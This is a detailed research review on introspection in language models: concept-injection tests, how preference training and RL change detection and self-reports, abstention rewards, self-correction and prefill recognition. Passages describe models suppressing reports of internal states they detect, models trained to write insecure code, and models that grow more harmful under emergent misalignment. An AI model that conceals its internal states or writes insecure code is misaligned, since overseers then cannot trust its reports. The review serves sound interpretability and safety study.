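Post-training doesn't guarantee success on Lindsey's test, which requires a model to both detect an injected concept and name it. According to the forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the post-trained Llama model passed none of the 400 trials with an injection and raised no false alarms in 80 trials without one. But the same model did report some injections when Lederman and Mahowald scored detection separately from naming.

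### Which part of preference training matters

Macar and colleagues tested what DPO contributes by taking the OLMo checkpoint from just before DPO and training it further in several ways. They used 5,000 pairs of replies from OLMo's preference data and adjusted only small matrices added to the network. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate after each kind of training.

| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
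|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with the two replies swapped at random in half the pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO with the two replies swapped in every pair | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |
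| SFT on the rejected replies | −16.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good replies did not help, so the benefit does not come just from training on better text. The frozen reference model in the DPO formula, which discourages large changes, was not necessary, and adding a similar restraint to SFT did not help. The exact formula was not important either. The other contrastive loss, which only requires the preferred reply to be more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin, worked just as well.

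The random swaps are the most informative control. The model still trained on the same pairs with the same loss, but the replies it moved towards no longer differed consistently from those it moved away from. It then lost the ability to tell injections from controls. Contrast alone is therefore not enough, and something about the preferred replies must also matter.

The effect does not depend on any one subject in the preference data, which covered eight areas, including safety, mathematics, code and text in other languages. Leaving out any one area still gave a difference of 8 to 14 points. Training on a single area gave a difference of between 3.8 points (safety) and 14.9 points (other languages). If the model had learned to detect injections from examples about its own nature or limits, one would expect the safety data to give the largest difference, but they gave the smallest.

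DPO applied directly to the base model gave +8.4, so SFT is not a necessary first step. But the result depends on β, the constant in the DPO formula, with +14.4 at a β of 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. For the Gemma base model, the best of three β values gave +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the finished assistant. Google's post-training must include something else that matters, which Macar and colleagues could not reproduce.

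They don't know why contrast has this effect. One clue is that it reduced false alarms much more than it improved the naming of concepts. The model detected and named 7.0% of injected concepts after DPO, compared with 4.6% after SFT on the preferred replies. A model that says "yes" to almost anything gets more chances to name a concept correctly, so the SFT figure overstates that model's ability. Still, the main visible change is that the model stopped reporting injections that hadn't happened. It may have become better at telling when a concept had been injected, or just more reluctant to say "yes".

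### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of hypnosis, which sometimes helps people remember more but also produces more false memories. Hypnosis may improve memory, or it may make people more willing to report memories they are unsure of.

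The threshold model used earlier to explain sudden jumps in reports is a simple case of this theory. If the signal is normally distributed with the same spread on both kinds of trial, the rates of hits (correct "yes" answers) and false alarms are enough to calculate its strength and the threshold:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

t = −Z(false-alarm rate)

Here Z turns a probability into standard deviations, so Z(50%) = 0 and Z(16%) ≈ −1. The sensitivity d′ is *m* from the earlier formula, the average signal when there is a disturbance, and *t* is still the threshold. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

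At strength 4, the Gemma base model had a hit rate of 39.6% and a false-alarm rate of 42.3%. Its sensitivity was therefore −0.26 + 0.19 = −0.07, which is practically zero, and its threshold was 0.19.

The assistant raised no false alarms, and Z(0) is minus infinity, which would make its sensitivity infinite. But a clean record over a limited number of trials doesn't show that a model never makes a mistake. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compares two ways of dealing with this and favours the log-linear rule, which adds half a trial to each of the four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct denials. Zero false alarms in N control trials then becomes a rate of

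0.5 / (N + 1)

Suppose there were 100 control trials, ten for each of the ten trial numbers. The corrected false-alarm rate is then 0.5%, which puts the threshold at 2.58. With a hit rate of 38.2%, the sensitivity is −0.30 + 2.58 = 2.28. With 1,000 control trials, the sensitivity would be about 3.0. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, roughly the highest plausible rate given no false alarms in 100 trials, it would be 1.6. Under all three assumptions, the assistant is far more sensitive than the base model.

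A higher threshold alone therefore can't explain the change. If the base model kept its sensitivity but used the assistant's threshold, it would report about 0.4% of injections instead of 38.2%. If the assistant used the base model's threshold, it would report 98% of injections, but it would also have the base model's high false alarm rate.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption of normal distributions, which is doubtful here because the assistant detects some concepts nearly always and others never. Raising a threshold can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so here it would have to remove all the base model's false alarms and almost none of its hits. That would require injections to produce a very strong signal on 38% of trials and, on nearly all the others, to suppress the "yes" that the base model often gives when nothing is injected. This is conceivable, but it would be an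 odd coincidence.

Macar and colleagues told the grader to count incoherent replies as "no", so a base model that detected injections but then produced garbled text would look insensitive. But to hide a sensitivity of 2.28, the injection would have to garble about 60% of the replies at strength 4. At lower strengths, the garbling would also have to shrink in step with the signal, because the rate of "yes" hardly changed. Garbling could have hidden a small sensitivity, but probably not one this large. The base model also differs internally from the assistant, where certain features promote "no" by default and weaken under injection. These features show this pattern much less in the base model.

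The results for OLMo are harder to interpret because they are differences between two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that such a difference mixes sensitivity with threshold. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 1 scores 38 points with a threshold of 0.5 but only 14 points with a threshold of 2. The gap between +14.4 for DPO on the SFT checkpoint and +8.4 for DPO on the base model may therefore reflect only a difference in threshold. However, as long as the two distributions have the same spread, the difference between the rates always has the same sign as the sensitivity, so a change in threshold alone can't turn it from negative to positive.

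The negative scores are strange, since a model that notices nothing should score about zero. Garbled replies could explain them if they were graded as misses. Suppose the SFT checkpoint said "yes" on 60% of trials with or without an injection, and injections garbled a fifth of its replies. Its hit rate would drop to 48%, giving a difference of −12 points. After DPO, false alarms were near zero, so garbling could no longer push the difference much below zero. Part of the rise from −11.5 to +14.4 may therefore come from the grading, but the positive score can't, because garbling only removes hits.

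### Locating noise without meaning

Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models with two disturbances that do not stand for any concept, dropout and Gaussian noise. Dropout sets a random share *p* of the numbers in a vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, zero on average, to every number. They applied one or the other to the outputs of the attention and MLP steps in every layer, on the tokens of a single sentence. Some developers use dropout to make training more robust, but nothing in the models' technical reports suggests that their training included either disturbance.

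Eight models from six families, with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, each read two sentences, A and B, and had to say which one the researchers had perturbed. The most probable next token counted as the model's answer. When the perturbation was strong enough, all of the models chose correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Most models reached 90% accuracy when the perturbed sentence was just three tokens long.

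A model might pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences on different subjects and asked, for instance, which was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. The models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly over a wide range of disturbance strengths.

Fornasiere and colleagues also asked whether models detect the disturbance because it makes the words less probable, which would fit the idea that models keep track of how surprising a text is. They compared the model's probability for the second sentence with and without the disturbance. In most models, the disturbance made the sentence *more* probable. They suspect that the models instead detect how far their activations are from their usual values at that layer and token, but they have not tested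 this.

Two Qwen models could tell dropout from noise to some extent. With the labels "masking" for dropout and "jitter" for noise, Qwen3-32B named strong noise correctly 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", didn't produce the same pattern. OLMo could not tell dropout from noise, and it stayed close to chance even after seeing labelled examples in the prompt.

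OLMo's base model could already locate a disturbance at above-chance rates, and every later checkpoint did so more than 95% of the time. When Fornasiere and colleagues compared only the logits for "A" and "B", the base model was almost perfect too. They then tested ten checkpoints from pretraining and found that accuracy stayed near chance until the last few, when it rose. The model had learned to answer simple questions about the content of the two sentences much earlier, so learning to choose between A and B does not fully explain the late rise.

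### Why a model can locate what it does not report

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models one sentence and asked whether anyone had perturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most said "yes" to at least 66% of the sentences with dropout and 96% of those with noise. The models seldom said "yes" to control questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbances did not produce a general bias toward "yes".

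The finished OLMo model rarely said "yes", even though it could find the disturbed sentence almost every time. Signal detection theory explains how both can be true. To choose between two sentences, a model doesn't need a threshold. It only has to pick the one with the stronger signal, and under the same assumptions as before it succeeds with probability

Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ, as before, turns standard deviations into a probability. A model with a sensitivity of 2.5 would choose correctly 96% of the time. If its threshold for saying "yes" were 4, it would report only 7% of disturbed sentences and practically none of the others.

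The base model needs a different explanation. It answered "yes" about half the time whether or not there was a disturbance, just as it did when asked how a coin had landed. If its "yes" answers had depended on the signal that guided its choice between sentences, it would have answered "yes" more often for disturbed sentences, whatever its threshold for answering "yes". It did not, so the base model must have had information about the disturbance that it could use to choose between sentences but not to answer the yes-or-no question.

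After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then made it say "yes" less often with either kind of disturbance. It became even more reluctant to say "yes" when the question had no right answer, as with the coin, but not when the right answer was clearly "yes". Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying "yes" without lowering its sensitivity, and that it taught the model general caution rather than a specific habit of denying disturbances.

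The conclusion about the threshold is well supported, but the conclusion about sensitivity is less certain for dropout because each checkpoint was tested over its own range of strengths. The SFT checkpoint's range started at a dropout rate of 6%, below which dropout did not affect its choice between sentences. The DPO checkpoint's range started at 26%. The model may therefore have become less sensitive to weak dropout after DPO, and the higher range could hide this.

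### A trace that comes before the ability

The base model's information about a disturbance could have come from pretraining or from the architecture itself. Rubin and colleagues investigated this with OLMo 3 32B. The model read nine numbered sentences while they added a vector to the residual stream on the words of one of them. The vector was four times the residual stream's typical length at that layer. They then compared the model's own choice of a number from 1 to 9 with the prediction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time.

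| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

At the first of these checkpoints, about 0.15% of the way through the first stage of pretraining, the model already carried the location of the disturbance to the place where it would answer, but its answer didn't depend on that information. By the end, with no post-training, the model could report the location nine times out of ten.

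The comparison between the two columns is not quite fair, because each probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The probes also show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses that information when it answers correctly.

The 89.6% comes from the most favourable injection layer and strength, with the vector added after the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 (of 64, numbered from 0), the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, though the probe still reached 83.1%. Early injections are more like changes to the input, because nearly the whole network then processes the altered sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly found that disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them. The base model's success is therefore weak evidence that it could notice a thought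 injected halfway through the network.

The trace appears even without training. In OLMo's checkpoint from before the first training step, the probe found the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues also built three networks with random weights, gave them the sentences without any question, and used a stronger injection. A probe just after the list was right 31.5% of the time and one placed 256 tokens later 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% without an injection. When they blocked attention from the disturbed words to later tokens, the trace disappeared. Random attention heads mix information from every earlier position, so some of the disturbance reaches later tokens even though no head has learned to detect it.

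The trace in random networks is fragile. A probe trained on numbered sentences fell to chance when Rubin and colleagues removed the numbers, although this also changed the length of the text. Training soon makes the trace much stronger. With a vector only as long as the residual stream, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% before training to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. So the architecture provides a channel, early pretraining makes it carry the location clearly, and the model connects it to an answer only much later.

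### Where the results still disagree

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the tests are kept apart. The table puts together the results for the OLMo checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Which sentence? | Dropout or noise: yes or no? | Injected concept: yes or no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Chance | – | – |
| Released base model | Well above chance | Chance | Many false alarms, no discrimination |
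| After SFT | Over 95% with two sentences | "Yes" rises with strength | Many false alarms, no discrimination |
| After DPO | Over 95% with two sentences | "Yes" still rises, but is rarer | Few false alarms, some detection |

The base model can locate a disturbance but can't report whether one occurred. This would make sense if pretraining had connected the disturbance's trace to a choice among sentences but not to the words "yes" and "no". Text prediction gives a model plenty of practice at picking out the item in a list that differs from the rest, but much less at judging a single state with nothing to compare it to.

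Studies still disagree about SFT. Fornasiere and colleagues found that the SFT checkpoint already distinguishes a disturbed sentence from an undisturbed one, and that DPO mainly makes the model more cautious. Macar and colleagues found that the model cannot tell injections from controls after SFT, and that the ability appears with DPO.

The tests differ in ways that could account for this. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer while the model read one sentence, then took the next token as its answer. Macar and colleagues added one vector about 40% of the way up the network, kept adding it while the model wrote, and graded the whole reply. This injection may have been too subtle for the SFT checkpoint to detect, or it may have damaged the replies in which the checkpoint would have reported it. If it damaged the replies, DPO contributed less to sensitivity in OLMo than the scores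 suggest, and might have reduced false alarms in a model that could already detect something.

Researchers could settle this by applying both kinds of disturbance to the SFT and DPO checkpoints at the same strengths, stopping the injection before the answer, and comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" over many trials. This continuous score would let them calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at every threshold. If the SFT checkpoint separated injections from controls as well as the DPO checkpoint did, preference training would have changed only the model's threshold for reporting an injection. Otherwise, preference training would have built at least part of the detector.

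## How could post-training reward self-monitoring, and how could it silence the reports?

Macar and colleagues showed that preference training helps OLMo distinguish injected thoughts from control trials, but not why. That training included no injected thoughts, so the benefit probably comes from something that post-training rewards for other reasons. A model can do better if it can tell when it is guessing, when it has made a mistake, or when someone else has written part of its reply. But post-training also teaches a model how assistants usually talk about themselves, which may lead it to deny a state that it detects.

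### Training a model on its own text

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) works on text that the model writes itself. It raises the average reward

J = Σ_y π(y) · r(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes the reply y, and r(y) is the reward for it. The network's state at the start of a reply helps determine which reply it will write. Information about that state is therefore information about the text that earns the reward. A circuit that registers that the network is about to guess, and changes the reply accordingly, can raise J directly. In pretraining the same circuit could only make the model less confident about someone else's next word.

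In post-training, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, whereas in pretraining the document continues in the same way whatever the model predicted. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that pretraining therefore gives a model no reason to keep track of the effects of its own outputs, but that post-training can give it one.

This argument fits RL much better than SFT or DPO, which usually train the model on replies that developers collected in advance. Rewards for the model's own replies therefore can't directly explain OLMo's improvement after DPO, which came before RL. But OLMo's earlier training data included reasoning traces, so the model may have imitated habits that RL had rewarded in other models.

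### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Consider again a model that is right 95% of the time on half the questions in a quiz and 5% of the time on the other half. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model answers everything, its average score per question is

½ · (0.95 − 0.05) + ½ · (0.05 − 0.95) = 0

If it answers only the half it is good at and abstains on the rest, it earns

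½ · (0.95 − 0.05) + ½ · 0 = 0.45

To do this, the model needs a signal that separates the two halves. Without one, it would get half of the questions it answered right, so it would average zero however often it abstained. The whole 0.45 therefore comes from the signal.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering everything scores ½ · 0.95 + ½ · 0.05 = 0.50 on average, while abstaining on the hard half scores only ½ · 0.95 = 0.475. Training then no longer rewards using the signal, because a 5% chance of a point is better than a certain zero. Abstaining on the hard half scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about a twentieth of a point, although the gain is tiny when the penalty is just above that threshold.

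Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this kind of scoring for the persistence of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They prove that if a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, abstaining never maximises the expected score, whatever the model believes. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only some. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer that is right with probability *p* then earns

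p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% gives the one-point penalty in the quiz, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of nine points.

Benchmarks affect training only indirectly, through developers who want good scores. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the reward itself. In the method they used, the model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply gets an advantage

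A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes one wrong answer, which earns −1, and one "I don't know", which earns 0. The abstention is above average, so it becomes more likely. If the model instead writes one right answer, which earns 1, and one "I don't know", the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. Whether training reinforces "I don't know" therefore depends on whether this particular model can find the answer. If abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1, an abstention never has a positive advantage.

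On four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult, the three-valued reward cut the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly from 53.1% to 20.5%. The share it answered correctly barely fell, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 38% to 60%. With the other reward, which treated abstentions as mistakes, the model almost entirely stopped abstaining and answered 63.3% of the questions wrongly.

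The trained model must have used some signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, but that signal need not concern its current state. For example, a model could learn that it does badly on obscure films and abstain whenever a question is about one. This would be self-modelling, and it would earn the same reward as monitoring its current state.

Ordinary RL for reasoning usually doesn't reward abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on mathematics problems this way and then gave them unanswerable questions. In one, the model had to find a number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest but not where the list began. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. On three sets of such questions, the trained models refused at most 16% of the time, and in most cases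 1% or less. Some refusal rates had fallen by more than 80%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on these. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions after this training, compared with 1% after ordinary RL, even though the added problems were all mathematical. None of the tests included answerable factual questions, so part of the increase may reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions. Besides, a model notices that a question has no answer by examining the question rather than itself.

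Other work confirms that abstention depends heavily on what training rewards. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining, and that letting a model reason for longer did not help it abstain. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for naming the missing information. The model became competitive with far larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, on such questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

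A reward can also make the signal valuable without asking the model to give up any answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence *q* along with its answer, and the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the quiz, a model that always stated 50% would earn 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per question. One that stated 95% on the easy half and 5% on the hard half would earn 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Training with this reward made stated confidence much better calibrated and kept accuracy high. It comes closer than the usual objectives to rewarding true self-reports, but it compares the report with whether the answer was right, and not with anything inside the network.

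### Catching mistakes in long reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It reaches the right answer 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, only 2.5% of steps stay wrong, and it reaches the right answer 60% of the time.

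This is a strong incentive to notice mistakes, but not necessarily to introspect. The model can find mistakes in its written reasoning by rereading it, as any other reader could. It has an advantage over other readers only if it also uses something the text doesn't show, such as how uncertain it was when it wrote the step.

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. The word became several times more frequent while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL, which prompted reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word's origin. They examined 18 runs that applied RL directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. OLMo 3 7B wrote it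 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces. RL later raised the model's rate from about 5 to about 12.7 per thousand tokens.

The behaviour can appear without the word that signals it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that partly pretrained models could already correct some flawed reasoning, and that they pointed out errors more often as pretraining continued. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), pretrained models reflected on their solutions to mathematics problems only about 0.6% of the time, although their hidden states differed between contexts with and without reflection. Models seem to begin learning self-correction during pretraining, and imitating reasoning traces makes it frequent.

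RL can still make self-monitoring more accurate. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo partial solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before RL, it did so after 47.1% of the solutions with a mistake and 19.9% of those without. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 1.29, meaning that OLMo got better at detecting mistakes, and the threshold fell from 0.85 to 0.66, meaning that it also reacted more readily. By contrast, DPO had made OLMo less inclined to report dropout and noise.

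The same kind of reward can also remove the outward sign of self-monitoring. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model until it wrote "wait" 7.5 times per thousand tokens, then trained it with RL on mathematics. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A reward for correct answers preserves a model's remarks about its own mistakes only if those remarks help it answer correctly.

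### Recognising words it did not choose

Training a model to resist prefills rewards it for distinguishing its own words from other people's. Evidence is mixed on whether models recognise their own writing in general. Lindsey suggests that when they do, they may compare the text with their earlier intentions, as in the prefill experiment.

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs that models recognize their own text by measuring the entropy of their predictions. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model predicted the next token with less uncertainty in its own answers than in any other model's. The difference was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

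In OLMo 3 32B, the base model showed no such advantage. After SFT, the advantage appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the user's turn and to plain text, and RL widened it further. The advantage therefore didn't require training on the model's own replies. The paper suggests that post-training makes a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its replies contain few surprising tokens. Even base models become more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, which makes the following tokens less surprising still. If this is right, recognition is a by-product of confidence, and training need not have rewarded it.

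An earlier study of Llama 3 8B, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), also found a difference between training stages. The chat model could tell its own texts from human-written ones, while the base model could barely do so, if at all. The study concludes that a model needs earlier exposure to its own text to recognize it. It also reports that the chat model had learned that its own texts tend to be longer, a cue that has nothing to do with introspection.

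Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report that someone had prefilled its reply. When they asked it to think of a food, it tended to settle on one before writing anything. If they began its reply with "Haggis is", it usually reported a prefill. Later attention heads read the question from the keys and values stored for the user's words. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced these with the keys and values for the request "Describe haggis", the model stopped reporting the prefill. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability of a report fell from more than half to below 1%.

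Conversely, when the model had chosen a food freely, the same replacement could make it report a prefill. The replacement worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, so the comparison must take place when the model is about to report.

They interpret this as a comparison between the reply and a stored intention, but the replaced keys and values also contain the question. Anyone who saw the request "Describe haggis" followed by an answer about pizza would suspect a prefill, even without access to the model's intentions. The case without any replacement is better evidence. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so the question alone doesn't explain why the model disowned it. The model must have compared the opening with something else, perhaps an intention, or perhaps only its knowledge of which foods it tends to name.

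The model's report of a prefill did not depend on its representation of surprise. When Asvin G. and Lindsey kept only the part of the change in the directions for surprise and entropy, the model's verdict stayed the same. So a model can become more confident on its own text through one mechanism and report a prefill through another, and training could strengthen either one alone.

### Learning to give the stock answer

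In the forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, gradientdissenter argues that training both encourages and discourages introspection. Imitation rewards a model for repeating what other language models say about themselves, so the model might learn never to introspect when asked, even if it can. For example, models can't say how many tokens a sentence contains, although gradientdissenter thinks they probably "know", since the number is an obvious property of their input.

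RL can reward introspection that improves an answer. A reasoning model that notices it doesn't know something can say so in its reasoning and avoid making up an answer. Noticing this may be more efficient than memorising which questions it can answer. gradientdissenter thinks this kind of reward is the most likely source of the introspective abilities researchers have found. It might produce only shallow abilities, such as recognising ignorance in the situations training covered.

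A reply to the post questions the example because hardly anything in training requires an exact count of tokens, and even a limit on length would reward only a rough estimate. The network may not contain the number, just as people are unaware of the hole in their field of vision. The reply suggests looking inside the network for features that track the count. This seems right, and it applies to introspection generally. A missing report is evidence of silencing only if the network has the information, and researchers need a way to check that without relying on the model's usual answer.

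Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found such a way for mistakes, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, a model corrected it. When its own reply contained the claim, it simply stopped there. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

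The self-correction blind spot, which is how much less often models correct an error in their own output than the same error from an outside source, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained specifically for reasoning, and was small or negative in reasoning models. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

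Tsui traces the problem to imitation. People who write or choose examples for SFT prefer polished replies, and in several common datasets the median reply contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets from reasoning models, the median replies contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Most of the test problems were about mathematics but over 98% of these examples were not, so the model probably learned when to use knowledge it already had.

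The 64.5% figure overstates how often this matters in practice, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Moving an error to the user's message also gives the model a new turn, which may be enough to prompt a correction. Even so, imitation can evidently stop a model from using an ability on its own text without removing the ability. The same could happen to reports of internal states if the training examples contain no such reports, or contain denials.

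### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection*, looked for a silenced report of this kind. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped injecting the concept and asked the model whether it had detected an injection. The words of the first exchange were the same in every trial, so the model could detect the injection only through the keys and values stored for those words.

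The model nearly always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Inside the network, the logit lens showed a much clearer difference. This difference emerged at around layer 48, peaked between layers 58 and 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

A more informative prompt let the signal reach the answer. It explained how a transformer can use its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without one, it rose only to 0.8%, a fourfold increase in the odds. If the prompt had simply made "yes" more likely whether or not there was an injection, the odds should have risen by about the same factor in both conditions, and the probability with an injection would have reached only 1.2%. The calculation is rough because these probabilities are averages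 over nine concepts, but the prompt evidently made the answer depend much more on the injection.

It is less clear why the prompt helped. The added document worked at least as well when the question wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning of the model's weights. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. However, a model can answer that question from the concept's effect, without detecting an intervention. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An ordinary test can therefore miss an ability, but no single prompt reveals it in every model.

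The model's responses to control questions with obvious answers hardly changed. Its responses to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may come from uncertainty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also use the model's choice from a numbered list to recover some information about which concept they had injected. They accept that this shows only that the concept persisted in the network, not that the model recognised it as injected.

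They suggest three reasons why the signal fades, none of which they tested. Human feedback may have taught the model that raters penalise claims to unusual abilities, and safety training may discourage claims of self-awareness in particular. Pretraining may already have made such claims unlikely. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

Learned denial has the most support so far. Macar and colleagues found that weakening a model's learned tendency to refuse increased its detection of injected concepts much more than its false alarms. But learned denial can't explain why the Gemma base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, could not tell injections from controls in its answers. Post-training in Gemma therefore seems to have improved detection while also discouraging the model from reporting what it detected. Applying the logit lens to the base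 model would help show whether it also contains a signal that doesn't appear in its answers.

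## Does learning a behaviour also teach a model to describe it?

Researchers can fine-tune a model on one narrow habit and then ask it what its habits are. If it answers correctly without having seen a description of itself, the self-knowledge is a by-product of training on something else. These experiments help explain introspection because researchers choose the training data and can look for what changed in the network.

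### Describing a new habit

Betley, Bao and colleagues reported the best-known cases in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of choosing a risky option over a safe one, none of which labelled the option as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models that had learned to write insecure code made statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

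In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Then they asked whether it preferred risk or safety, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All its answers matched its training. They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write code with security flaws, and it described its code as insecure in 85% of its answers.

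They also taught Gemma 2 27B a game in which it had to get the user to say a target word without saying it first. Some questions asked for a definition of the target word, or for a film title that contained it. The model's answers were right 66% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

A model's self-description can also change when later training changes its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after training made them more harmful, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weak and inconsistent in those fine-tuned on code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of untrained self-knowledge unreliable.

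### Reporting the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse description, and a model has a fair chance of guessing it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary agents. An agent called Macbeth always chose between flats, for instance, and one called Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each agent had five random weights ω between −100 and +100. The agent chose the option *o* with the higher score

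Σ_i ω_i · o_i

where o_i is the option's value on attribute *i*, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor space, and two flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 32 = 22, while one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26. Macbeth takes the second flat, despite its lower ceilings. The training examples contained such choices but never the weights.

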